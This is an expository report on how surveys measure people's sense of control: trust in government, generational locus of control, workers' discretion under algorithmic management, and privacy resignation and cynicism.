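The OECD averages suggest that using trust in government to guess whether people feel they have a say would give the wrong answer for roughly one adult in five. About 52 percent of people feel they have no say, and 22 percent of those trust the government anyway, which makes 11 percent of the population. Of the 31 percent who feel they do have a say, 31 percent don't report trust, which makes another 10 percent. The error could be larger if trust were used to guess people's actual influence.

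Changes in trust are also hard to interpret. In polls by CBS News and *The New York Times*, trust rose from 31 percent in January 2001 to 55 percent in October, after the attacks, but nobody thinks Americans gained that much control over their government in those nine months. In one experiment, AI raised trust while lowering people's sense of control. People who lost influence could trust the government more if it served them well, or less if they noticed and resented the loss. In a survey meant to detect disempowerment, rising trust alongside a falling sense of having a say should cause more concern than ordinary grumbling about politicians.

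These findings are reliable only if people say what they think. Under an authoritarian government, respondents can't be sure who will see their answers, so it is safer to claim to trust the leadership. Researchers try to get around this with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and ask how many are true for them, but not which ones. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government." If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 2.0, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer.

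Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran list experiments in China. When asked directly, about 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but estimated support in the list experiments was only 50 to 70 percent. The gap isn't always this large. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used the same method to study Putin's popularity in early 2015, and their estimate was within ten points of the result from direct questions. List experiments are imprecise, because each person reveals so little.

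Fear could therefore make trust look highest where people have the least influence. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, Valgarðsson and colleagues found rising trust in parliament only in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and, since 2000, Russia. Some of those increases may be sincere, since Russian incomes, for example, grew quickly in the 2000s. But people may also become more careful about what they tell interviewers when their country becomes less free, and surveys would then record rising trust just as people were losing influence.

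## Do younger generations feel less control over their lives?

Americans have largely stopped believing that government listens to them, but most still feel in charge of their own lives, though young adults less so. Gallup interviewed 6,732 American adults in February and March 2026, and about two thirds felt mostly able to shape their own path (Ash, 2026, *Opportunity Thrives Where Communities Are Strong*). The share was 75 percent among people aged 55 or over and 60 percent among those aged 18 to 34. Each generation may feel less control than the one before, or young people in any era may feel less control than their parents. To find out which, researchers need at least to know what young people said decades ago.

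### Two ways to ask about control

When the psychologist Julian Rotter introduced locus of control in 1966, he defined the external type to include people who find life unpredictable, as well as those who attribute events to luck or powerful others. Nowicki, Iles-Caven and colleagues (2021) quote this definition in *Locus of Control* and complain that researchers often misuse the idea. Of the people it covers, only those who think the powerful run everything are reporting anything like disempowerment.

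Rotter's questionnaire has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents pick the statement in each pair that is closer to their own view. One pair offers "Many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck" and "People's misfortunes result from the mistakes that they make." Choosing the first adds one point to the score. According to the reference article *Locus of Control*, only 23 of the pairs count, so scores run from 0 to 23, and a high score indicates an external locus of control. The other six pairs help to disguise the purpose of the test, according to a guide from UC San Diego. Having to choose between statements prevents habitual agreement from distorting the score, but it also forces a choice on people who think both statements are partly true.

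Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler published the mastery scale in 1978, in a study of how adults in the Chicago area coped with stress. Respondents agree or disagree with seven statements about themselves, such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me." Five of the seven express powerlessness, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content lowers the score.

The same person can score differently on the two scales. A waiter may believe that people mostly become bosses through luck, which is an external answer on Rotter's scale, and still feel able to run his own life. Some of Rotter's pairs are also about politics, including one with the external statement that the world is "run by the few people in power." The mastery scale therefore measures more directly whether people feel in control of their own lives, but the best-known evidence about generations comes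 from Rotter's scale.

### Comparing students across four decades

In 2004 Jean Twenge, Liqing Zhang and Charles Im collected Rotter scores that other psychologists had reported for American college students since 1960, and found that students had become much more external. The average student in the 2000s was more external than 80 percent of students in the early 1960s, according to a summary of the result in Twenge and Campbell's *Generational differences in psychological traits and their impact on the workplace* (2008).

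Twenge calls the method cross-temporal meta-analysis. It compares people of about the same age who answered the same questionnaire in different years, and it works roughly like this:

1. Collect the average score of every student sample from journal articles and dissertations.
2. Record the year in which each group of students answered.
3. Fit a straight line through the averages, usually giving large samples more weight. The slope of the line, b, is the change in points per year.
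4. Multiply b by the number of years to get the total change.
5. Divide the total by s, the standard deviation of individual students' scores, which measures how widely students differ from one another.

The effect size for the 42 years from 1960 to 2002 is therefore

d = 42b / s.

If scores rose by 0.08 points a year (an invented figure), the total rise over 42 years would be 3.36 points. Dividing that by a standard deviation of 4 points among individual students gives a d of 0.84. Sample averages differ from one another much less than individual students do, so dividing by the spread of the averages instead would make the same change look far larger.

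An effect of 0.84 matches the published comparison, because on a bell curve 80 percent of people fall below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average. If one student were picked at random from the early 1960s and another from the 2000s, the later student would be more external about 72 percent of the time. This is a large change for a psychological trait, but the 1960s student would still be more external in more than a quarter of pairs.

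Some of the rise may reflect opinions about politics. At least four of the 23 scored pairs concern politics or world affairs. If the share of students choosing the external statement had risen by 40 percentage points on each of those four, the average score would have gone up by 1.6 points, nearly half of the 3.36 points in the example. A shift that large is imaginable, since the share of Americans who trusted the government fell by 41 percentage points between 1964 and 1974. But the 2004 analysis found a similar rise among schoolchildren, who answered a different questionnaire, so politics is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

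### Who the students were

These studies mostly used convenience samples, meaning whichever students were available, often psychology students at the researchers' own university. Such sampling would distort the trend little if the same kinds of people had gone to college throughout, but the expansion of college changed who the students were, just as it changed who the graduates were in the efficacy surveys.

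Income is one difference that could matter. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults in households making $180,000 or more felt able to shape their own path, compared with 54 percent in households making less than $36,000. If poorer families felt less control in earlier decades too, sending more of their children to college would by itself have made the average student more external.

Trends can also depend on which campuses supply the data. Twenge and Campbell report that narcissism rose among students at 27 campuses around the country but not at the University of California, which they attribute to the large share of Asian students in the Californian samples. Even if they are right, a trend in locus of control could also depend on the choice of campus.

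Trzesniewski and Donnellan (2010), in *Rethinking "Generation Me"*, avoided much of this problem by using national samples of high-school seniors from 1976 to 2006. Their data came from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey that selects schools across the United States, so it includes students who never go on to college but misses people who have dropped out. Among 477,380 students, they found little evidence of meaningful change in locus of control, or in self-esteem, hopelessness, loneliness and life satisfaction. With about 15,000 students a year, even a trivial change can be statistically significant, so changes should be judged by their size.

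The two results conflict for the years they share. If locus of control had moved in a straight line, the 26 years from 1976 to 2002 would have produced a change of

(26 / 42) × 0.84 = 0.52 standard deviations,

which a survey of this size could hardly have missed. One way out is that most of the change came before 1976, in the years when trust in government was falling fastest. Monitoring the Future also uses different and fewer questions than Rotter did, and these may have missed something that Rotter's scale picked up. Or the change was partly a product of which students psychologists happened to test. For the period since 1976, the national samples are the better evidence. Nothing comparable covers the 1960s, so the early rise could well be real.

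### Since 2006

The Monitoring the Future survey of high school seniors has continued, and Miech, Johnston and colleagues (2025) document its 2024 round in *Monitoring the Future*. One statement in the survey is "People like me don't have much of a chance at a successful life," and *The Anxious Generation, Ch. 7, Online Supplement* tracks responses to it from 1977 to 2021. The statement doesn't mention politicians or world affairs, so growing cynicism about Washington should affect these responses less than it affects Rotter scores.

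The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt used this survey to argue that young people's sense of control did change after 2006. In an essay excerpted in Hot Air's *Why the Mental Health of Liberal Girls Sank First and Fastest* (2023), he concludes that Gen Z, roughly those born from the late 1990s on, "has become more external in its locus of control." This is compatible with Trzesniewski and Donnellan's findings, because their data end before that generation reached its last year of school. Haidt treats the shift as support for the idea that the messages young people absorb, especially on the left, are disempowering them. The survey answers can't establish that, since expensive housing or pandemic school closures could also make an 18-year-old feel that effort won't be rewarded.

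Locus of control can also change in adulthood. In *Events associated with stability and change in adult locus of control orientation*, Nowicki, Ellis and colleagues (2018) tested British parents before the birth of a child and again six years later. They found that changes in locus of control were associated with stressful events, such as relationship trouble. If events can change locus of control in adults in their thirties, a bad decade could make people of every generation feel less in control.

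### Age, period and cohort

Researchers distinguish three reasons why one group might feel less control than another. An age effect comes from getting older, a period effect comes from living through a particular time and applies to everyone, and a cohort effect comes from having been born at a particular time. These effects are hard to separate because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so two people who differ in one of these must also differ in another.

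Suppose felt control changes by *a* with each year of age, by *p* with each calendar year, and by *c* with each later birth year. The table shows what each kind of study can estimate.

| Study | What it compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One survey, such as Gallup's | People a year apart in age, at the same time | *a* − *c* |
| Repeated surveys of one age group, such as Monitoring the Future | This year's 18-year-olds and last year's | *p* + *c* |
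| A panel, which follows the same people | A person now and the same person a year later | *a* + *p* |

Running all three doesn't solve the problem, because the third result is the sum of the first two. The researcher has only two independent results for three unknowns, and adding more respondents or years doesn't change that. To separate the effects, the researcher has to assume something about one of them, for example that *p* is zero.

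Calling the rise among Twenge's students generational relies on this assumption. The students were all about the same age, so the trend measures *p* + *c*. If Vietnam and Watergate made Americans of every age more external, students in later years would have scored higher even if their generation was no different from their parents'. Sudden changes are easier to interpret than gradual ones. If people of all ages became more external in the same year, a period effect would be the obvious explanation.

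The 15-point gap in Gallup's survey could also be either an age effect or a cohort effect, and a single survey isn't enough to determine which. If it is an age effect, today's young adults will feel more control as they get older, and nothing in society is changing. Only a cohort effect would be cause for concern, because today's young adults would then stay at around 60 percent and the national figure would fall as older people die.

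Age alone is less likely to explain how much control the oldest people feel. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (2025) reports that people who were 55 to 64 in 2006 gradually felt less control as they aged, yet participants in 2018 reported more control than participants in 2006 had. The researchers suggest that economic development caused the increase, which would be a period effect. Alternatively, people who felt little control may have been more likely to die before 2018, leaving those who felt more control to answer the survey.

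Age may also affect some feelings of control more than others. Older people tend to report more constraints, such as poor health, while their belief in their own abilities declines less. A questionnaire mostly about obstacles could therefore show a decline in sense of control with age, even if one about competence shows almost none.

### Two thirds or nine tenths

The wording of a question can matter more than the respondent's age. Gallup asked people to choose between "I mostly feel able to shape my path, even when things are difficult" and "I mostly feel pushed by circumstances beyond my control" (*How Opportunity Takes Root*). About a third chose the second.

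In September 2025, the Harris Poll surveyed 2,009 American adults online for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank. Respondents first read a definition of agency as "the ability to exercise control over one's own life." Abeyta and Routledge report in *Agency in America* that 90 percent then agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they had agency over their lives. Even for personal finances, where people felt the least control, the figure was 84 percent.

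The different questions probably explain most of the gap between the Archbridge and Gallup results, though the samples also differed. It's very unlikely that a fifth of Americans stopped feeling in control of their lives over that winter. Archbridge's respondents only had to agree that they have agency, and few people like to say they have no control over their lives. Some people also habitually agree with survey statements, which raises the figure further, as does counting "somewhat agree." Gallup made people choose which description *mostly* fits them, and there's no shame in choosing the alternative, because anyone can be unlucky in their circumstances.

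Both figures could be accurate. If they held for the same population, at least 23 percent of adults (90 minus 67) would say both that they have agency and that circumstances mostly push them around, which is about seven in ten of those who feel pushed. A single mother with two jobs could honestly give both answers, since she makes real decisions every day but has little choice about most of what shapes them.

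Young adults report the least control in each of these surveys. The Archbridge Institute suggests that this could reflect either the usual difficulties of early adulthood or something specific to this generation. Income doesn't fully explain the age gap in Gallup's data, because the gap also appears within high-earning households. Young adults also aren't more pessimistic in general. Among people aged 18 to 34, 69 percent agreed that they have a great future ahead of them, compared with 58 percent of those 55 or over, though older people have fewer years ahead of them.

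People can feel in control of their own lives without feeling heard in their community. About two thirds of Gallup's respondents felt in control of their lives, but two thirds were also not confident that anyone would listen to their ideas for improving their community.

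## How much control do workers report when software manages them?

Asking people whether they control their lives is vague about what they control. Questions about control at work are more concrete, because most employees know whether they are allowed to decide what to do next and who will object if they do.

Much of the research on job control goes back to a 1979 paper by Robert Karasek, who argued that the strain of a job depends on how its demands combine with the worker's control over it. A surgeon and a call-center agent may both have to work fast, but the surgeon decides much of how the work gets done, while the agent reads from a script with a timer running. Karasek predicted the most strain in jobs like the agent's, with high demands and low control. He expected jobs like the surgeon's, with high demands and high control, to be good for learning.

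A simple version of the model is

S = aD − bC − cDC,

where S is strain, D is demands and C is control. One more unit of demand adds a − cC to strain, so if c is positive, control cushions workers against demands. If c is zero, control still lowers strain, but by the same amount in a busy job as in a quiet one. Researchers have long disagreed about c, though high demands with low control is the worst combination either way.

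Studies that followed workers over time support that prediction. *What is Happening to Participation at Work*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, summarizes research, much of it on Nordic workers and British civil servants. Among people with very intense work, those with low control had on average a 30 percent higher risk of cardiac illness than those with high control. Everyone in that comparison had demanding work, so it doesn't show how low control affects people in less demanding jobs.

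### Trends in Britain and the EU

Britain's Skills and Employment Survey asks employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. Answers run from 1 ("not much at all") to 4 ("a great deal"), and researchers average the four answers and round the result. An employee who answers "a fair amount" every time scores 3 and doesn't count as having high discretion.

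By this measure, Gallie and colleagues found that the share of employees with high discretion fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2024. The survey included roughly 3,000 interviews in each of those years, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. Only 32 percent of the people selected in 2024 took part, but the survey used random sampling and face-to-face interviews throughout.

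Between 2017 and 2024, discretion fell most among associate professionals (such as technicians), care workers and sales staff. Women had overtaken men in discretion by 2012 but lost their lead, partly because so many of them work in care and sales. Managers' software may have contributed, but it can't explain the whole history, since discretion also fell sharply between 1992 and 2001.

British employers also hold more meetings at which staff can speak up. In 2024, 74 percent of employees reported such meetings, but only 28 percent thought they had much say in decisions affecting their work. The increase in meetings therefore doesn't show that workers have gained influence.

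Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, asks workers whether they can choose the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. Its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* is based on face-to-face interviews with 36,644 people in 35 countries. Managers, professionals and technicians scored highest on an index of skills and discretion, and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and laborers, scored lowest.

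Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* shows that this index has risen since 2010, but its components moved in opposite directions. Workers got more training and more chances to use their skills, while their ability to influence work processes and apply their own ideas declined. They also gained control over their hours. The share of employees who can adapt their hours within limits rose from 16 percent in 2010 to 22 percent in 2024, although employers still fix the hours of about six in ten.

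A changing mix of jobs can also hide a loss of control. Professionals are the largest and fastest-growing group in the EU workforce, and they tend to have more discretion than other workers. Suppose that 45 percent of professionals and 25 percent of everyone else have high control, and that professionals grow from 20 to 30 percent of the workforce. The overall share with high control then rises from 29 to 31 percent even if no job changes. If the share in each group falls by two points over the same period, the overall share stays at 29 percent.

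### How many people have software as a manager?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. It does not have to involve AI. A program that gives the next delivery to the nearest driver counts, and so does one that cancels the shifts of workers with low ratings.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely, mainly because surveys ask different people about different things. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) is based on managers' reports of what their firms use. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents AIM-WORK, a survey for the European Commission that reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries by calling random mobile numbers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European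 workplaces* (2026) uses employees' answers from the 2024 working conditions survey.

| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain (OECD) | The firm uses any of 15 kinds of tool | 79% of firms |
| Managers in the United States (OECD) | Same | 90% of firms |
| Managers in Japan (OECD) | Same | 40% of firms |
| EU workers (AIM-WORK) | A device automatically allocates their shifts | 24% |
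| EU workers (AIM-WORK) | A device automatically allocates their tasks | 21% |
| EU workers (AIM-WORK) | Low ratings can automatically cancel their shifts | 7% |
| EU employees (Eurofound) | A program monitors their performance | 19% |
| EU employees (Eurofound) | A program allocates their tasks | 18% |
| EU employees (Eurofound) | A program determines their hours | 10% |

The managers' figures are higher partly because a firm counts even if it uses a tool on only a few people. A company with 500 employees that uses software to direct its 50 drivers counts as a whole firm in the managers' figures, but only a tenth of its staff would report being managed this way. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also note that the OECD's definition includes simple digital monitoring, such as recording working hours. Workers' reports can undercount, because people can't report a ranking they have never seen.

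Wording probably explains much of the difference between 24 and 10 percent for working hours. AIM-WORK asks whether shifts are "automatically allocated" through a device such as a phone. A nurse whose supervisor writes the roster and sends it through an app might well say yes to that, but she would be less likely to say that a program determines her hours.

Totals need even more care. EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament, puts the share of EU workers affected at 42.3 percent, citing the same 2024 survey that Eurofound uses. Eurofound's three shares for employees add up to 47 percent, so a total of 42.3 percent would mean that almost nobody was under two of these systems at once, which is unlikely because the practices tend to go together. Either EPRS used a wider definition or it counted some people more than once. Adding shares can greatly overstate the total. In AIM-WORK, the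 figures for eight practices add up to 96 percent, although 39 percent of workers reported neither digital monitoring nor algorithmic management.

### Do these workers report less control?

Workers managed by software report less control over their work, but on average the difference is very small. In AIM-WORK, the number of algorithmic practices a worker reports has a correlation of −0.05 with the worker's autonomy over the order, method and speed of tasks. If half of all workers were managed by software and half weren't, that correlation would correspond to a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations. A randomly chosen worker from the managed half would then report less autonomy than one from the other half about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap.

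This average combines very different results for different kinds of software. About 7 percent of EU workers have jobs where cameras, sensors or vehicle trackers monitor them physically and software also directs their work. Another 2 percent are subject to every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found lower autonomy and more stress in both groups. They found no such disadvantage among the 9 percent, mostly in offices, who work with software that monitors their computer activity and scores their performance. Pay in this group was, if anything, above average. Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) also found the strongest links with lost discretion where software controls how people do tasks and how fast.

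The results also vary by country. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) find links between algorithmic management and lower autonomy almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. They credit labor market institutions in the West, and German works councils have limited what employers may monitor. A Norwegian survey published by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, supports this explanation. Workers under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, but fewer reported such harm in workplaces where employees had influence over decisions. However, employers who consult their staff may simply be better employers, with or without the software.

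Karasek's model helps explain why software could harm workers even where they keep their discretion. Eurofound compared employees who were under algorithmic management with those who were not, and found the clearest difference in job demands, especially the amount and pace of work. Results were mixed for job resources, which include autonomy and support from colleagues. Eurofound calls a job strained when demands exceed resources, so its finding of more strain under algorithmic management doesn't by itself show a loss of control. Monitoring seems to be the worst of the three functions. In strained jobs, employees with automated monitoring reported more exhaustion than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. Automated task allocation did not change the effects of strain.

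None of these surveys can show that the software caused the low autonomy. Employers find it easiest to automate the management of jobs that are already standardized, so a warehouse picker may have had little discretion before the scanner was introduced. AIM-WORK and the European Working Conditions Survey each questioned people only once, whereas a convincing study would interview the same workers before and after their employer installed a system and compare them with people in similar jobs elsewhere. The small correlation could also understate the true one, because workers who don't realize that software manages them are counted in the comparison group.

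### AI tools that add discretion

Software can also give workers more room to decide. Eurofound reports that people who use generative AI at work have fewer monotonous tasks and are more likely to assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they are professionals or managers. Assessing one's own work is similar to the British survey's item on quality standards, though for some users it may just mean checking what the chatbot wrote. Professionals already had more discretion, and probably more freedom to try the tools, so the association may partly reflect who uses AI.

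In AIM-WORK, 30 percent of workers had used AI for their job in the previous year, and most of them said it made their work easier. Over a third of workers in white-collar occupations had used it, compared with 6 percent in elementary occupations. These figures date from late 2024 and early 2025, so use is probably higher now. Workers whose only digital tools were mobile devices reported the most algorithmic management, with an average of 1.62 practices, compared with 0.87 for those who used computers, mobile devices and AI. If that division persists, AI may make an analyst feel more in control while algorithmic management makes a delivery driver feel less in control, and a national average could stay flat.

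### Free to log off

Survey questions about control are hardest to apply to platform workers, who find jobs through an app or website. Many can choose when to work, which most employees can't. But Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes how the platform's software matches workers to tasks, often sets time limits, and guides how workers do the tasks and in what order. Job-control questions cover these same aspects of work. Client ratings also affect a worker's reputation on the platform. Three quarters of the online platform workers in Eurofound's survey reported constant time tracking, and half reported surveillance of their screens.

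A hypothetical courier can log on whenever she likes, but the app sets her fee for each delivery and ranks couriers by how many offers they accept. Top-ranked couriers get the evening slots, which pay €15 an hour, and the rest earn about €9 an hour. If she turns down bad offers for a week and loses her rank, she will earn €120 less for 20 hours of work the following week. If asked, she could truthfully say that she chooses her own hours, but not that she can refuse a job without losing money.

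AIM-WORK found a similar mixture among the self-employed, some of whom work through platforms. The 4.4 percent who were subject to every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management reported almost average autonomy for self-employed people (0.03 standard deviations below the mean) but the most stress of any group (0.19 above the mean). They may be overlooking how much the software decides for them, but Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues say they can't rule out that some use it to organize their own work.

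Self-selection makes the answers even harder to interpret. People who care most about flexible hours are the most likely to choose platform work, and those who resent the app can leave. Suppose 40 of 100 new couriers feel controlled by the software. If 20 of those 40 quit within a year, along with 6 of the other 60, the share who feel controlled falls from 40 percent to 27 percent (20 of 74), even though no courier has gained control.

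Workers' expectations can also shift. Someone who once planned her own route means more by "a great deal" of influence than someone who has only ever followed an app. Economists and philosophers call a preference adaptive when people come to want only what they believe is available. Workers who no longer want to plan their routes may stop noticing that they can't. The real loss of discretion among British workers since 2012 is larger than ten points if they now expect less discretion, and smaller if better-educated workers have come to expect more.

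Answers to questions about specific facts depend less on workers' expectations. Survey researchers could ask couriers whether they can change the order of their deliveries, or what happened the last time they declined one. Researchers would need the platform's records to study ratings that workers never see.

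## Why do people accept data collection they say they cannot control?

Couriers can quit an app they resent, but avoiding data collection altogether is much harder. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans feel as if they have little control over data* reports that in 2019 most Americans felt they had little control over the data that companies and the government collect about them. Roughly six in ten thought it impossible to go through daily life without someone collecting their data. Most of them presumably kept their phones and loyalty cards anyway. Researchers call this gap between concern and behavior the privacy paradox.

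There are three common explanations. People may think the exchange is fair because they get a discount or a free service for their data. They may misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Or they may dislike the collection but have given up resisting it. Continued use amounts to consent only in the first case.

The gap between people's privacy concerns and their behavior may be smaller than the term "privacy paradox" suggests. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, surveyed 1,398 American social media users in 2023 and found that people who worried more about companies and government agencies also did more to protect themselves from them. They conclude that there is no paradox, but the correlation was only 0.25. Differences in concern therefore account for about 6 percent of the differences in self-protection, and many worried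 people still do little.

Respondents were also less confident about protecting their data from institutions than from other users (an average of 4.0 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale). The midpoint average of 4.0 is hard to compare with Pew's seemingly bleaker result because the questions were different and these respondents came from an opt-in panel and spent over five hours a day on social media.

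Findings on AI assistants are also mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Xu and Li in which people who worried more about voice assistants did not share less with them. In another study, by Lutz and Newlands, worried owners of smart speakers were more likely to take precautions, such as deleting recordings or turning the speaker off during private conversations. Both studies date from 2021, before chatbots became common.

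### A fair trade?

Marketers like the first explanation because it means people who hand over their data have agreed to the trade. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) tested it against the third explanation in a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. The sample was random, though only about 10 percent of the people selected took part.

Interviewers asked respondents whether they would give their usual supermarket information about all their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts. Forty-three percent said they would and 52 percent said they would not. Respondents also judged three general statements about such trades. Ninety-one percent disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them "without my knowing." Averaged over the three statements, only 21 percent accepted such trades in principle.

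To count as resigned, a respondent had to agree with both of these statements:

- "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online."
- "I've come to accept that I have little control" over this.

Eighty-four percent agreed with the first statement, 65 percent with the second, and 58 percent with both. Someone who agrees with every statement would count as resigned, so the true share of resigned people may be somewhat lower. Resignation didn't differ by age or gender, but it was more common among white and better-educated respondents.

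Turow and colleagues report that 57 percent of the people who took the supermarket deal were resigned, while 32 percent believed in tradeoffs. They conclude that people who give up their data are more likely to do so while resigned than because they have weighed the costs and benefits. But resignation was just as common among people who did not take the deal. The last column of this table is calculated from the published percentages.

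| Group | Share of all respondents | Share of those who took the deal | Share of the group that took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 58% | 57% | 42% |
| Not resigned | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Accepts tradeoffs in principle | 21% | 32% | 66% |
| Does not | 79% | 68% | 37% |

People who believed in tradeoffs were much more likely to accept the deal, while resignation made no difference. The survey therefore doesn't show that anyone accepted because they were resigned, but most people who accepted want a kind of control they don't think they have, which is enough to undermine the marketers' claim. A supermarket discount may also be a poor test of the effect of resignation, since people who refuse lose only the discount. Resignation should matter more where people lose more by refusing, for example when a bank pushes its customers to use an app.

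Some people think the exchange is worthwhile, and the survey probably undercounts them, because a shopper can object to secret data collection and still think an open offer from a supermarket is fair. Of the people who took the deal, 60 percent agreed that a store may use what it knows about them to build a picture of them that improves its service. About 26 percent of all respondents therefore took the deal and approved of this kind of profiling, compared with about 25 percent who took it while resigned. Some people must belong to both groups, since the two add up to more than the total who accepted.

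Other research also suggests that benefits matter. In a 2016 study of Facebook that Wang and colleagues cite, the benefits people saw in sharing information were a better predictor of how much they shared than their privacy concerns were. A German study of a COVID-19 contact tracing app, which followed the same people over time, found that concerns put them off less when they thought the app was more useful. Benefits can explain why people share data, but people who find a service useful may still wish it collected less.

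### Do people know what they are agreeing to?

Many people who accept data collection haven't thought through what a company could learn from it. Turow and colleagues had their interviewers name things that the supermarket might infer from the groceries, and acceptance fell each time:

- **No inference mentioned:** 43 percent accepted
- **Whether the shopper buys low-fat food:** 33 percent
- **When the shopper takes vacations:** 22 percent
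- **The health of the shopper or a family member:** 21 percent
- **The shopper's race or ethnicity:** 19 percent

Respondents also took a true-or-false quiz with 13 statements about data collection and pricing. Half got six or fewer right. Tossing a coin would get 6.5 right on average, though respondents could also say they were unsure. Almost two thirds didn't know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. The name "privacy policy" probably misleads people.

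People who did well on the quiz were more willing to trade their data, and also more likely to be resigned. This suggests that ignorance was not the main reason for accepting. Willingness rose most steeply with knowledge among people who were not resigned. Those in this group who knew the rules and were still prepared to share fit the fair-trade explanation best.

People who know more about data collection tend to be more resigned to it, which suggests that those who feel powerless over their data are often right about how little influence they have. Teaching the public how data collection works could therefore make people feel less in control, while their actual influence stayed the same or grew slightly.

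### From resignation to cynicism

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, turned the survey finding into a theory. They define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance. Turow and colleagues cite an estimate that an internet user would need 25 days a year to read every privacy policy they came across. Someone who clicks "accept" without reading saves that time and usually gives up very little, because the policy isn't negotiable.

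Draper and Turow also argue that routine corporate practices encourage this sense of helplessness, and that companies benefit from it. Companies plausibly do benefit, since customers who have given up are less likely to change their settings or demand new laws. But that doesn't show that companies make people feel helpless on purpose, because a legal department that writes long policies to avoid lawsuits would have the same effect.

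Privacy cynicism is a related idea from research in Germany. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) define it in *Privacy cynicism* as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust toward how online services handle personal data, which makes protecting oneself seem futile. They think it helps people cope. A woman who distrusts a social network but wants to see photos of her grandchildren on it can escape her discomfort by deciding that nothing she does would make a difference.

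Hoffmann and colleagues based this on in-person and online discussions with German internet users in 2014. They picked out remarks that matched earlier research on cynicism, so the discussions show that some people think this way but not how many. To find that out, Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini (2020), in *Data Capitalism and the User*, developed a questionnaire that treats resignation as a fourth part of cynicism and used it in a 2017 survey of 1,008 people in Germany. The remarks in the table come from the discussions, and the last column comes from the survey, as Hrastović (2022) summarizes it in *Paradox or Cynicism*.

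| Part of cynicism | What it means | Example | Predicted less self-protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | Services pursue their own interests at the user's expense | "Every movement, every click is recorded by someone, analyzed." | No |
| Uncertainty | The user doesn't understand the risks | "any hacker could do you harm" | No |
| Powerlessness | The user can't affect what happens to the data | "you can't really influence that if you're not an expert" | No |
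| Resignation | The user sees no point in trying | "I'm quite careless with my data." | Yes |

Grant's (2021) summary of the same title reports that powerlessness was the most common of the four and resignation the least common. Many Germans therefore felt powerless over their data without having given up. Researchers would overestimate how many people have stopped protecting themselves if they read only the powerlessness answers, and would miss how powerless people feel if they looked only at behavior.

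Germans with better internet skills felt less uncertain, powerless and resigned, though no less mistrustful. This may not conflict with the finding that Americans who knew more were more resigned, because the American quiz mostly covered what companies can and may do with data, while internet skills help people do something about it. German law also gives people more rights over their data than American law does.

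Later American surveys have produced conflicting results on how cynicism relates to self-protection. Van Ooijen and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making*, surveyed 993 people and found that cynical respondents protected themselves less. Feeling more vulnerable was associated with taking more precautions among less cynical people, but fewer among the most cynical. Wang and colleagues expected a similar pattern but found a small effect in the opposite direction, with concern more closely linked to self-protection among cynical respondents.

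Both studies used the same short scale, which includes the statement "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online." People who have given up would agree with it, but so would people who are happy with their privacy settings. In Wang and colleagues' data, people who scored higher on cynicism tended to be more confident that they could protect themselves from institutions (a correlation of 0.33) and to see more benefits in sharing data with them (0.31). Someone in despair wouldn't answer that way, so the scale probably measured a good deal of contentment.

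Researchers have also proposed the concepts of privacy apathy, privacy fatigue, privacy helplessness and surveillance realism. In *Privacy Cynicism*, Ranzini, Lutz and Hoffmann try to distinguish all four from cynicism. Because these terms overlap, it is safer to compare the scales' questions than their names.

### When falling concern is bad news

Companies and regulators can easily count how many people use a service and how many complain, but neither number shows whether users consent. People who see no point in resisting also see little point in complaining, so complaints could be rarest among those who feel they have the least control. The same problem would arise with AI systems that people can't realistically avoid, such as those an employer or welfare office requires.

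Asking people how concerned they are is better, but people can also become less concerned because they feel they have no control. One participant in the German discussions said, "By now, I really don't think much about it anymore," and added that people have no control over their data. In a survey about worry, that person might have counted as unconcerned.

The American measure of resignation has a similar weakness, because it only counts people who still want control. Suppose that, as in 2015, 84 of every 100 people want control and 58 of those 84 have accepted that they have little of it. Over the next ten years, 20 of the 58 get so used to data collection that they stop wanting control, which would be an adaptive preference. The share of people who want control falls from 84 to 64 percent, and the share who are resigned falls from 58 to 38 percent. Among people who still want control,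 the resigned share falls from 69 to 59 percent. All three declines look like progress, although nobody has gained any control.

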